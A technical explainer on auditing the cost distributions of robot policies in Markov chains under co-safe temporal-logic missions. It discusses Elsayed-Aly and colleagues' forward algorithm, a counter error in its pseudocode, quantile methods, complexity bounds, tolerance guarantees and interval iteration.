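The drop-off now needs two states, one for when the robot passes through it and one for the end of the mission. Every delivery costs 1 more than in the original problem, so the mean cost is 4.25, and 5% of deliveries cost 23 or more. An auditor who skipped the automaton and computed the cost of first reaching the drop-off would get 1 for every run. The policy would then pass the test P(X > 20) ≤ 0.01, although the true probability is 5%.

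The policy's actions may need to depend on how much of the mission is complete. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) points out that a memoryless policy on the product becomes a policy with memory on the original model, with one memory value for each automaton state. If a network took the automaton state as input during training, the auditor should build the product with the same automaton. If the policy has some other memory m, the states of the product are triples (s, m, q).

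### How large the automaton can get

As with a policy's memory, the chain grows by at most a factor of the number of automaton states. For n waypoints in a fixed order, the automaton needs n + 1 states, because it only counts the waypoints visited. If the order is free, it needs 2ⁿ states, one for each set of waypoints the robot may have visited. Ten waypoints need 11 states in a fixed order and 1,024 in a free order, and twenty need 21 and more than a million. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use the free-order mission (F w2) ∧ (F w5) ∧ (F w6) for a drone that watches a road network, so their automaton has eight states.

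Under a fixed policy, the product is often much smaller than this. If the policy always visits the waypoints in the same order, only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ sets occur, and a builder that adds states as it reaches them never creates the rest.

The automaton can be far larger than 2ⁿ in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi prove that its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their proof uses sequences that contain binary words of n digits, then a marker, then one more word. The main requirement is that the last word also appears before the marker, which a formula whose length grows only with n² can express. By the time it reaches the marker, the automaton must have recorded which of the 2ⁿ possible words have occurred, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion. Robot missions rarely compare long histories in this way, so the number of waypoints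 that can be visited in any order is more likely to be the obstacle.

### Where the cost stops

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues define the total cost X using k, the number of states in the shortest good prefix. X is the sum of the costs of the first k − 1 actions if the run satisfies the formula, and infinite otherwise. In a direct delivery in the original problem, the shortest good prefix is depot, pick-up point, drop-off, so k is 3 and X is 1 + 1 = 2. X does not include the cost of the action the robot takes after it arrives.

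The word "shortest" matters because some translations into automata recognise completion too late. In F(drop ∧ (X ditch ∨ X ¬ditch)), the disjunction is always true, since the next state is either the ditch or not, so the formula is equivalent to F drop. An automaton built literally from the formula still reads one more label before it accepts. Kupferman and Vardi call the prefixes that such a translation recognises informative, to distinguish them from good prefixes in general. The delay is harmless for a yes-or-no check, because every satisfying run of a formula in the simple fragment eventually has an informative prefix, but a cost audit would count one action too many. The remedy is to mark as accepting every automaton state from which all continuations lead to acceptance.

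Elsayed-Aly and colleagues also introduce a notation for questions about X. On one line, a query has the form

R^{f(r)}=? [ψ],

where r names the cost to add up, ψ is the co-safe formula, and f is the property of the distribution that the auditor wants, such as the mean E, the variance, the most likely value, VaR or CVaR. Two examples:

- R^{Var(energy)}=? [F(goal1 ∧ F goal2)] asks for the variance of the energy that a robot uses until it has visited goal 1 and then goal 2.
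- R^{CVaR₀.₉(cost)}=? [F(pick ∧ F drop)] asks for the CVaR at level 0.9 of the cost of a delivery. For the short road in the original problem the answer is 13.1.

The notation specifies what is counted separately from when the counting ends, so an auditor can ask about time, energy and money for the same mission. For an MDP whose policy is not yet fixed, "min=?" or "max=?" replaces "=?" to request the best value that any policy can achieve. This version is defined only for the mean and CVaR.

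### Missions that can fail

In the original delivery problem, every run ends at the drop-off, even if it goes through the ditch. Suppose the parcel is fragile and the mission is ¬ditch U drop. The automaton now needs an absorbing failure state, which it enters when a run goes into the ditch. The short-road policy and its induced chain are unchanged, but 5% of runs now have an infinite cost.

| Short road | F(pick ∧ F drop) | ¬ditch U drop |
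|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 3.25 | ∞ |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 13.1 | ∞ |
| VaR at 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 22 | ∞ |

Any chance of failure makes the mean infinite. It also makes CVaR infinite at every level below 1, because the worst share of outcomes always includes some failed runs. Both measures are therefore the same for a policy that fails once in a million runs as for one that fails every time.

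VaR at level α is finite if the probability of success is greater than α. If the two are equal, it is finite only if the cost of successful runs is bounded. On the short road, the probability of success is 0.95 and the cost of successful runs is unbounded, so the probability of a cost of at most v is below 0.95 for every finite v, and the VaR at level 0.95 is infinite.

A tempting way out is to average over the successful runs only. For the short road this gives 2.25, which is lower than the 3.25 for the mission that tolerated the ditch. Making the mission stricter has apparently made the policy cheaper. The effect is stronger for a policy that gives up. Suppose the robot can also park at the pick-up point forever, and a third policy tries the short road once and parks if it comes back:

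| Policy, for ¬ditch U drop | Probability of success | Mean cost of successful runs | P(X > 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Short road | 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.05 |
| Short road once, then park | 0.76 | 2 | 0.24 |

Mean cost of success ranks the policy that abandons a fifth of its deliveries first and the one that never fails last, so any report of this average must also include the probability of success.

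The last column does not have this weakness, because a failed run has infinite cost, which exceeds every limit, so it counts against the policy. In *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2017) plan with guarantees of this kind on the probability that a robot completes its task within a time limit.

Another option is to assign each failed delivery a finite total penalty, C. The short road then has a mean of 2.1375 + 0.05C, which is below the long road's 4 as long as C is less than 37.25. This makes the mean usable again, but the verdict depends on C, and somebody has to justify that number.

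### How robot planners treat failure

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes have used co-safe missions on real machines for over a decade. In *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (2014) they deployed the method on a mobile service robot that could receive new tasks while it was already at work. Later work with Faruq, *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (2019), plans on a map whose nodes are places in the robot's environment. A poster on the same work gives this mission:

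((¬v0) U v1) ∧ ((¬v0) U v6) ∧ ((¬v0) U v18).

The robot must visit nodes 1, 6 and 18 in any order, and it must not enter node 0 before it has visited all three. The automaton has nine states, eight for the possible sets of visited nodes and one for failure. No policy can complete this mission with certainty.

For such cases Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, rank policies by three criteria in strict order: the probability of finishing, progress towards completion where finishing is impossible, and cost. In their test case, a robot must visit a set of rooms, some of which may be inaccessible. The second criterion favours policies that visit the remaining rooms after the robot finds one locked. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) also compares costs only among policies with the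 highest probability of success. In its delivery example, where somebody may steal the parcel, this rules out a policy that never succeeds, however low its cost.

A strict order prevents a policy from ranking well because it gives up and so has a low cost. It also means that a gain of 0.0001 in the probability of success outweighs any saving. Many users would rather set a minimum probability of success and weigh success against cost above it. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) does this for workers and robots in a Portuguese vineyard. Each plan must succeed with probability at least 0.95, and the planner then looks for good compromises between success and cost. The queries cover only whether the mission reaches a success state, so they need no nested formulas. A robot that photographs vine leaves to identify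 the variety succeeds with probability 0.97 per attempt at a cost of 1. Two such tasks without retries would succeed with probability 0.94, which is below the minimum, so the plan has to allow for retries and their cost.

Xuan and Wang set a minimum probability for one co-safe mission while maximising the probability of another. In their example, a robot should maximise its probability of reaching place A but must reach place B with probability at least 0.9. It starts in one of two positions, each with probability 0.5. From the first it can visit B and then A, provided it remembers whether it has been to B. From the second it can reach only one of them, and the best policy chooses B with probability 0.8. The robot then reaches B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An auditor of this policy needs a product with two automata and a separate query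 for each mission. A single query for "A and B" would return 0.5, which does not determine either probability.

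## Computing the cost distribution forward through the chain

Once the product chain exists, computing the return distribution is straightforward. All the probability starts on the initial state and moves along the transitions one step at a time, accumulating cost as it goes. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues give this procedure as Algorithm 1 of their paper. It takes a Markov chain in which each state s has a single fixed cost r(s), a set of target states, and a tolerance ε > 0. For a mission, the targets are the product states in which the automaton accepts.

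### Algorithm 1, line by line

The algorithm keeps a table indexed by state s and total cost i. Each entry is the probability that the run is in s and has accumulated a cost of i after the steps computed so far.

1. Line 1 finds the closed groups of states that contain no target. A group is closed if each of its states can reach all the others and no transition leads out of it (the technical name is "bottom strongly connected component"). A run that enters such a group never completes the mission, so its cost is infinite. Line 1 also gives the initial state with total 0 a probability of 1 and sets up two counters: the probability of not having reached the target, which starts at 1, and the probability of being in a dead end, which starts at 0.
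2. Line 2 subtracts the second counter from the first. The difference is the undecided mass, the probability that a run has neither completed the mission nor entered a dead end. The loop continues while it exceeds ε.
3. Line 3 creates an empty table for the next step.
4. Lines 4 to 6 copy the entries for target states unchanged, because the cost of those runs is final.
5. Lines 7 to 12 spread every other entry over the possible next states. An entry of p for state s and total i adds p × P(s, s′) to the entry for s′ and total i + r(s).
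6. Lines 13 and 14 handle next states that are dead ends. Their share goes to the dead-end counter and leaves the table.
7. Line 15 replaces the old table with the new one, and the loop returns to line 2.
8. Line 16 adds up the entries for each total over all states. The result, together with the dead-end counter as the probability of infinite cost, is the return distribution.

Line 1 misses states that lie outside every closed group but lead only to dead ends. Runs in these states count as undecided until they enter a closed group, which adds a few passes but does no other harm. An implementer can avoid the delay by searching backwards from the targets and treating every state the search doesn't reach as a dead end.

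The loop always terminates. From any state outside the dead ends, a run can reach a target or a dead end within as many steps as the chain has states. If q is the smallest probability of doing so from any of these states, the undecided mass after k such blocks of steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which eventually falls below any positive ε. Without line 1, a policy that fails in 5% of runs would leave 5% of the mass undecided forever, and the loop would never end for ε below 0.05.

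The forward computation can still take a long time. If a robot leaves a waiting state with probability 0.001 per step, reaching a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ takes about 11,500 passes.

### Why the costs are whole numbers

When costs are whole numbers, different histories can have the same total and share a table entry. If each of ten steps costs 1, 2 or 3, there are 59,049 possible cost sequences but only 21 possible totals, from 10 to 30. If the three costs were 1, 100 and 10,000, there would be 66 totals. If each step could cost any real number in an interval, a table could not list every possible total.

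The auditor can handle fractional costs by multiplying all costs by a common denominator and dividing the results by it at the end. For example, multiplying by 4 turns costs of 0.5 and 1.25 into 2 and 5. Scaling adds no entries to the table, because the table stores only totals that occur.

Because costs are non-negative, the total so far never exceeds the final cost, so a run that has passed a limit of 20 stays above it. The loop would also run with negative costs, but the total so far would no longer be a lower bound on the final cost.

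For continuous costs such as driving times, *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) approximates the distribution of the total with a smooth curve instead of a table. The curve is a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the sum of a fixed number of independent exponential waiting times.

### From the depot to the drop-off

For the short-road policy and the original mission, the first four passes look like this:

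| Passes | Delivered | Still under way | Undecided mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Depot, cost 0: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | None | Pick-up point, cost 1: 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Cost 2: 0.76 | Pick-up point, cost 2: 0.2; ditch, cost 2: 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Cost 2: 0.76; cost 3: 0.152; cost 22: 0.04 | Pick-up point, cost 3: 0.04; ditch, cost 3: 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 4 | As before, and cost 4: 0.0304; cost 23: 0.008 | Pick-up point, cost 4: 0.008; ditch, cost 4: 0.0016 | 0.0096 |

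After n ≥ 2 passes, the robot is at the pick-up point with probability 0.2ⁿ⁻¹ and in the ditch with probability 0.2ⁿ, so the undecided mass is 6 × 0.2ⁿ. Reaching a tolerance of 10⁻³ takes six passes, and reaching 10⁻⁵ takes nine.

Each pass advances the chain by one step, regardless of that step's cost. Deliveries with a cost of 22 appear in the third pass, before any with a cost of 4, because getting out of the ditch is a single high-cost step.

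Line 16 sums over all states, including those where the robot is still under way. With a tolerance of 0.05, the loop stops after three passes and gives a probability of 0.2 for a cost of 3. The true probability is 0.152. The other 0.048 belongs to undecided runs that have cost 3 so far and will all cost more. Returning the undecided mass as a separate number is safer, since its effect on the mean, VaR and CVaR depends on where those runs end up.

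### Two counters that do not match

The paper's text is a better guide for reimplementing the method than its pseudocode. The text defines both counters as running totals. The first is the probability that the run has not reached the target by the current step, and the second is the probability that it is in a dead end. Subtracting the second from the first correctly gives the undecided mass.

In the pseudocode, however, line 3 resets the first counter to 0 on every pass, while the dead-end counter keeps accumulating. Runs that entered a dead end on an earlier pass are no longer in the table, so the first counter doesn't include them, but line 2 still subtracts them. The loop as printed therefore stops once the undecided mass is at most ε plus the probability of having entered a dead end before the latest pass. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues print the same lines in the extended version of March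 2024.

The fragile-parcel mission, ¬ditch U drop, shows the effect. Suppose that construction of the product stops when the robot enters the ditch, so that the ditch is a dead end with a transition to itself. The short-road policy then gives these values:

| Passes | "Not at target" counter as printed | Dead-end counter | Difference | True undecided mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
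| 2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.04 |

After three passes the difference is 0, so the loop stops even with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. It reports a failure probability of 0.048, although the true value is 0.05. If the requirement allowed at most 4.9% of deliveries to fail, the policy would wrongly pass.

Early failures make the error much larger. In the mission that tolerates the ditch, suppose that the robot breaks down for good in half of all attempts to leave the depot. After two passes the printed counters are 0.12 and 0.5, and the loop stops with 12% of runs undecided. The output is a cost of 2 with probability 0.5 and an infinite cost with probability 0.5. This result omits the ditch, which affects 2.5% of all deliveries. The reported probabilities still add up to 1, so the common check of their sum doesn't catch the mistake.

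The fix is to set the first counter in line 3 to the current value of the dead-end counter instead of 0. An implementer can also drop the first counter and add up the table entries for non-target states directly.

The slip can't have affected the paper's published results. The evaluated chains all have finite mean costs, so their runs reach the target with probability 1, and the printed loop is correct when there are no dead ends. The program may also differ from the pseudocode. Readers can check this in the source code, which Elsayed-Aly and colleagues have published along with the benchmark models.

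### Speed

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues compared the forward computation with distributional value iteration, which repeatedly updates a cost distribution for every state. They used standard benchmark chains that model protocols for signing contracts (EGL), electing a leader among several processes, and recovering a ring of processes from a faulty configuration (Herman's protocol).

| Chain | States | Transitions | Largest cost allowed for | Forward computation | Distributional value iteration |
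|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGL, N = 8, L = 3 | 5.4 million | 5.5 million | 40 | 1 s | 439 s |
| EGL, N = 8, L = 5 | 9.6 million | 9.7 million | 50 | 1 s | 4,345 s |
| Leader, N = 10, K = 4 | 9.4 million | 10 million | 30 | 15 s | 577 s |
| Leader, N = 8, K = 6 | 12 million | 13 million | 20 | 9 s | 163 s |
| Herman, N = 13 | 8,200 | 1.6 million | 100 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Herman, N = 17 | 130,000 | 130 million | 140 | 2,369 s | 1,234 s |

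The forward computation is far faster on the first two protocols because it produces a distribution for the initial state only, which is all an audit needs. It is slower on Herman's protocol, which Elsayed-Aly and colleagues attribute to the larger costs there. More possible costs mean more passes, more totals for each state, or both, and each table entry requires visiting every transition out of its state.

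The density of the chain probably matters too. In the EGL chain, each state has about one outgoing transition, so probability passes through most states only once. In the largest Herman chain, each state has about 1,000 outgoing transitions on average, so after a few steps nearly every state is likely to hold some probability, and each further pass has to process almost the whole chain.

The number of states is therefore a poor guide to the running time. In the paper's tests on policies from standard and distributional value iteration, the forward computation took less than a second for a drone-surveillance model with 17,000 states at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. It took about half an hour for a grid with obstacles, which had 23,000 states but a mean cost of about 400, even at the looser tolerance of 10⁻³. Distributional value iteration took 97 seconds on the same grid, but it stored only every third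 cost.

### Working upwards through the costs

The forward method advances by steps. An older family of methods advances by cost. Write F(s, i) for the probability that a run from s completes the mission at a cost of at most i. For any state that is not a target,

F(s, i) = Σ P(s, s′) · F(s′, i − r(s)),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. F is 1 at a target and 0 whenever the remaining budget is negative. If every step costs something, each level depends only on lower levels, so one pass from i = 0 upwards fills in all the values. States that cost nothing refer to their own level, and the auditor has to solve a system of linear equations for them.

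On the short road, F(pick-up point, 1) is 0.76 and F(pick-up point, 2) is 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.912. Leaving the depot costs 1, so these are also the probabilities that a whole delivery costs at most 2 and at most 3. At level 20, F for the depot is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2¹⁹), which answers the audit question about P(X > 20) exactly. This method is better when an audit has a single, small cost limit.

Dividing all costs by a common factor reduces the number of levels. In an example from Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016), in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, 90% of airport passengers go through a 20-minute security check. The others spend 15 minutes in a first stage, possibly go through extra screenings of 5 minutes each, and need another 10 minutes at the end. In units of five minutes, a limit of half an hour is only level 6. If each extra screening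 happens with probability 0.2, then 99.6% of passengers get through in that time. (The paper prints 99.996%, which would require a probability of 0.02.)

According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), the older way to obtain such results was to store the accumulated cost in the model's states, which makes the model grow with the limit. Storm instead runs a series of checks on the original model. A user can compute a whole distribution by raising the limit step by step, as Volk and colleagues do for the board game Orchard with limits from 0 to 40 rounds. Their curve shows the highest probability of winning that any policy can achieve within each limit, so different points may belong to different policies. An induced chain has no choices left to maximise over, so the same loop gives the cumulative distribution of one policy.

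Storing the total in the state works only if histories with the same state and total are merged. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) does this for several costs, such as time and energy. Merging reduces a doubly exponential structure to a singly exponential one, and merging during construction avoids building the larger structure. For each cost, one extra value represents all totals over the limit.

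### Searching for a quantile

Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, instead fix a level and look for the VaR, a quantile of the cost distribution. The simplest method is to raise i until F is at least that level. For the short road and a level of 0.9, the search ends at i = 3.

A search also needs to know when to give up. If the level exceeds the probability of success, the answer is infinite, and the auditor can compute that probability first. Otherwise Ummels and Baier prove that the answer is at most

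k · n · c · mⁿ.

Here n is the number of states a run can pass through before the target, c is the largest cost, m is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities, and k is a small whole number that grows as the level approaches the probability of success. For the short road, n is 3, c is 20, m is 25, and k is 3 at level 0.9. The bound is 2,812,500, while the true value is 3. The bound covers the worst case and does not estimate typical running times.

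For Markov chains, the large bound adds little computation because Ummels and Baier's method can skip most of the costs below it. The method first splits every expensive step into steps of cost 1, so the ditch becomes a row of twenty states. To find the probability of going from one state to another at a cost of exactly 2r, it multiplies the probabilities for the two halves, each of cost r, and sums over the states the run could be in at the midpoint. A similar formula covers 2r + 1. To reach a cost of 1,000, the method computes the probabilities only for 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 62, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. A binary search below the bound then needs only a few dozen such calculations.

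To make the jumps, the method needs probabilities between all pairs of states, and the splitting makes the chain up to c times as large. This is infeasible for a chain with millions of states.

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues name two practical implementations of quantile queries, one by Klein and colleagues (2018) for a single objective and one by Hartmanns and colleagues (2020) for several. Both unfold the model over successive amounts of cost. Hartmanns and colleagues also propose controlling the numerical error with interval iteration, which computes lower and upper bounds. Both methods target selected quantiles, whereas Algorithm 1 produces the entire distribution up to the undecided mass.

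### Exact formulas and fractions

Sometimes a short formula captures infinitely many probabilities. The generating function of the cost X is the power series

G(z) = P(X = 0) + P(X = 1) z + P(X = 2) z² + …,

in which the coefficient of zⁱ is the probability of a cost of i. Adding 1 to the cost multiplies the series by z. For deliveries that start at the pick-up point, the short road therefore gives the equation

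H(z) = z × (0.76 + 0.2 H(z) + 0.04 z²⁰).

Solving for H and multiplying by another z for the departure from the depot gives

G(z) = z² (0.76 + 0.04 z²⁰) / (1 − 0.2 z).

Expanding this fraction reproduces the distribution, 0.76 z² + 0.152 z³ + 0.0304 z⁴ + …. The fraction's derivative at z = 1 is the mean, 3.25. No tolerance is needed because the fraction represents the distribution without truncation.

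*Does a Program Yield the Right Distribution?* (Chen, Katoen and colleagues, 2022) uses generating functions to analyze probabilistic programs with unbounded loops and infinitely many states. Its central result is that, for a class of programs that terminate with probability 1, a computer can decide whether the output has exactly a specified distribution, such as a uniform or geometric one or the distribution of a sum of finitely many such variables. An engineer could use this method to check a proposed cost distribution.

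Each state in the induced chain contributes one equation, and the degree of the polynomials in the solution can be as high as the sum of all the states' costs. The method therefore suits small chains with regular loops better than a 28,000-state chain induced by a neural network policy.

If the undecided mass reaches 0 after finitely many steps, Algorithm 1 itself can be exact. The auditor sets ε to 0 and stores the probabilities as fractions to avoid rounding. For the robot that tries the short road once and then takes the long one, three passes give costs of 2, 5 and 22 with probabilities 19/25, 1/5 and 1/25. Under the plain short-road policy, the robot can return to the pick-up point any number of times, so some mass stays undecided after every pass.

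Fractions can still help there when a probability is very close to the threshold, as with the short road's VaR at level 0.95. Computing by cost levels gives the probability of a cost of at most 21 as exactly 19/20 × (1 − 5⁻²⁰), just below 0.95, so rounding cannot change the result. But the denominators grow with every level, so exact arithmetic is slow on large models.

### Large costs

All the table methods become slow when the costs are large and irregular. Suppose a chain has 50 stages, and a fair coin decides at each stage whether the run incurs that stage's cost. The probability that the total is at most B is the number of subsets of the 50 costs whose sum is at most B, divided by 2⁵⁰. If no cost exceeds 100, there are at most 5,001 possible totals. With costs of up to fifteen digits, the chain's description still fits on a page, but every subset can have a different total, so the table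 can grow to more than 10¹⁵ entries.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies the problem of deciding whether a run reaches its target within a budget B with at least a given probability. A table with a column for every cost up to B takes time proportional to B. The paper measures the input in binary digits, so a cost of one billion counts as 30 digits, and each additional digit in B doubles the work. Such algorithms are called pseudo-polynomial, and the paper examines how far a better algorithm could avoid this growth.

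For chains without cycles, Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is complete for PP, a complexity class that contains NP. Their hardness proof uses a subset-counting problem much like the one above. An algorithm that is fast for all costs written in binary would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

Cycles seem to make the problem harder. For general chains, it is at least as hard as deciding whether an arithmetic circuit, built from additions, subtractions and multiplications, outputs a positive number. The output can be too long to write out, because repeated multiplication lets a circuit with n gates produce a number on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Haase and Kiefer showed that polynomial memory is enough to solve the budget problem for all chains. Haase and colleagues later placed it in the counting hierarchy, which researchers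 believe is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory.

Checking a finished policy is easier for an auditor than deciding whether any policy stays within the budget with the required probability. Haase and Kiefer prove that the second problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

These results concern exact answers for every input. Simulation can estimate P(X ≤ B) to within 0.01 with 99% confidence from about 26,500 independent runs, however many digits the costs have. But no realistic number of runs would determine the answer in a case like the VaR at level 0.95, where it depends on a probability of 10⁻¹⁴.

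## What a stated tolerance guarantees

The forward computation stops once the undecided mass is at most ε, and its output lists every undecided run at the cost it has reached so far. Let X be the true cost of a run and Y its cost in the output. If the run has completed the mission or entered a dead end, Y equals X. If it is undecided, Y is at most X, because costs are never negative. So Y underestimates X with probability at most ε and otherwise equals it.

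Let F(x) be the true probability of a cost of at most x, and F̂(x) the computed one. Every run with X ≤ x also has Y ≤ x, so F̂(x) is at least F(x). The runs that F̂(x) counts by mistake have Y ≤ x but X > x, and all of them are undecided. Therefore

F(x) ≤ F̂(x) ≤ F(x) + ε for every finite x.

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues state this guarantee for single cost values instead. In their Equation 1, the computed probability of a cost of exactly i is at least the true probability and exceeds it by at most ε. This can't hold at every i unless the output is exact, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if some computed values are too high, others must be too low.

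A fair coin is enough to show the problem. Each toss costs 1, and the run ends at the first head. With a tolerance of 0.25, the computation stops after two tosses:

| Cost | True probability | Computed probability | F | F̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.9375 | 1 |

At a cost of 3, the computed probability is 0 and the true probability is 0.125, which contradicts Equation 1. The cumulative columns satisfy the inequality in every row. For single values, the computed probability is off by at most ε in either direction.

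In an audit of costs, any error makes the policy look better than it is, because the true probability of a cost above x is at least the computed one and may exceed it by up to the undecided mass. Suppose a requirement allows at most 4.9% of deliveries to cost more than 20. With a tolerance of 0.01, the computation for the short road stops after four passes, with a computed probability of 4.8% and 0.96% of the mass still undecided. The true probability could be anywhere from 4.8% to 5.76%, so the audit can't yet determine whether the policy passes. One more pass raises the lower end to 4.96%, which shows that the policy fails.

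### Value-at-risk

With a tolerance of 10⁻³, the computation for the short road stops after six passes, with an undecided mass of 0.000384. Deliveries that have finished at a cost of 6 or less have probability 0.949696. The computation counts the undecided runs at their cost so far, which is also 6, so F̂(6) is 0.95008 and the computed VaR at level 0.95 is 6, while the true value is 22.

A smaller tolerance hardly helps. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the computation stops after nine passes and the computed VaR is 9. This VaR rises by 1 with each further pass and is not correct until the 22nd pass, when the undecided mass is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

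The remedy is to compute the VaR twice. Leaving the undecided runs at their cost so far gives a lower bound, and setting their cost to infinity gives an upper bound. After six passes, the VaR is guaranteed to lie between 6 and 22. Adding the smallest possible remaining cost to each undecided run would tighten the lower bound, but here only from 6 to 7.

The VaR jumps because 0.95 falls on a flat stretch of the cumulative distribution. The robot ends up in the ditch in exactly 5% of deliveries, so F rises to almost 0.95 over the first few cost values and then barely changes until 22. A tiny error in F̂ therefore shifts the VaR by 16. By contrast, the lower and upper values at level 0.9 are both 3 even after three passes, with 4.8% of the mass undecided.

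There seem to be no published figures on how often such near-ties occur. In the example, after six passes, the two values differ at less than 0.2% of levels between 0 and 1, but these include both 0.95 and 0.99, because the levels and the model's probabilities are round numbers. At 0.99 the error is small, since the two values are 22 and 23. A large error also requires a wide gap in the costs at that level, which usually means a rare, high-cost event. Large errors are most likely in a hand-built model whose designer set a failure rate of exactly 5% or 1%, since probabilities estimated from data are seldom round numbers.

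### The mean and conditional value-at-risk

The tolerance limits the fraction of runs for which the output is wrong, but not the size of the error. Suppose that on leaving the depot the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck. Being stuck costs 1 per step, and at each step the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting free and completing the delivery. The expected cost of being stuck is a billion, which adds 1,000 to the mean cost of a delivery. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the computation still stops after nine passes and gives a mean of about 3.25, although the true mean is about 1,003.25. The bound on F̂ still holds because only one delivery in a million is affected.

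To bound the error in the mean, the auditor needs to know what the undecided runs have yet to pay. Let h(s) be the expected remaining cost from state s until the mission is complete. The future of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, so the undecided runs in s are too low by h(s) on average. If u(s) is their probability, then

true mean − computed mean = Σ u(s) · h(s) ≤ ε · H,

where H is the largest expected remaining cost of any state that still holds undecided runs.

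For CVaR, Elsayed-Aly and colleagues quote a formula that makes the argument short:

CVaR(X) = min over b of { b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The minimum is at b = VaR. Since X is never below Y, max(X − b, 0) exceeds max(Y − b, 0) by at most X − Y. Replacing Y with X therefore raises the expression in braces by at most the error in the mean divided by 1 − α for every b, so the minimum rises by no more than that either. The true CVaR is therefore never below the computed one and exceeds it by at most ε · H / (1 − α).

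On the short road, without the chance of getting stuck, H is 20, the cost of getting out of the ditch. The results after six passes, using the actual undecided mass in place of ε, are:

| Measure | Computed | True | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X > 20) | 0.04992 | 0.05 | 0.04992 to 0.05030 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 6 | 22 | 6 to 22 |
| Mean | 3.248 | 3.25 | 3.248 to 3.256 |
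| CVaR at 0.95 | 22.218 | 22.25 | 22.218 to 22.371 |

The CVaR is off by only 0.03 at the very level where the VaR is off by 16.

These bounds assume that the mission succeeds with probability 1, which a search of the chain's graph can confirm.

The guaranteed error can exceed the difference between the policies being compared. In Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' grid with obstacles, if H is taken over all states, it is at least the mean cost from the start, which is about 400. At their tolerance of 10⁻³, the guaranteed error in the mean is then at least 0.4, twice the difference between the two policies' means. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the tolerance alone does not guarantee that.

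### Bounding the remaining cost

The guarantee now depends on H, and an estimate of H that is too low would make the guarantee false. The expected remaining costs satisfy one equation per state,

h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · h(s′),

where r(s) is the cost of the step from s, and h is 0 once the mission is complete. For large chains, model checkers usually solve such equations by value iteration. The program sets every h(s) to 0, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new values, and repeats.

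After k rounds, the value for s is the expected cost of only the next k steps. It approaches h(s) from below, so value iteration never produces an upper bound. Programs usually stop when the values hardly change between rounds, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. In the stuck robot example, the values for that state are almost exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program that stops at a relative change of one in a million stops at a value of about a million, which is a thousandth of the true value.

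A limit on the absolute change can fail even faster. Suppose being stuck costs nothing, but getting free leads to a repair that costs 1,000. The first round gives 0 for the stuck state and 1,000 for the repair. The second gives 10⁻⁶ for the stuck state, and no other value changes. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the program stops there, although the stuck state's true value is 1,000. Real model checkers have had this problem. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) reports that implementations of value iteration can return probabilities that are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

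*Reachability in MDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2014) proposed interval iteration as a remedy. The program runs value iteration twice in parallel, once from lower bounds on the true values and once from upper bounds. Raising a state's value before an update never lowers any value after it, so updated lower bounds are still lower bounds and updated upper bounds are still upper bounds. The true values therefore always lie between the two, and the program stops when the bounds are close enough.

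For probabilities, the lower values can start at 0 and the upper values at 1. The program first sets the probability to 0 in states that cannot reach the target, since otherwise the upper values could stay at 1 forever. Expected costs have no natural upper bound. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018), Haddad and Monmege's method covered only probabilities, and Baier and colleagues extended it to expected rewards.

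One way to get a ceiling is the following. Suppose that, from every unfinished state, the next k steps have an expected cost of at most m and leave the mission unfinished with probability at most q. Then H ≤ m + q · H, and so H ≤ m / (1 − q). For the pick-up point and the ditch with k = 1, m is 20 and q is 0.24, which gives 26.3. Interval iteration then proceeds as follows:

| Round | Pick-up point: lower | Pick-up point: upper | Ditch: lower | Ditch: upper |
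|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.3 | 0 | 26.3 |
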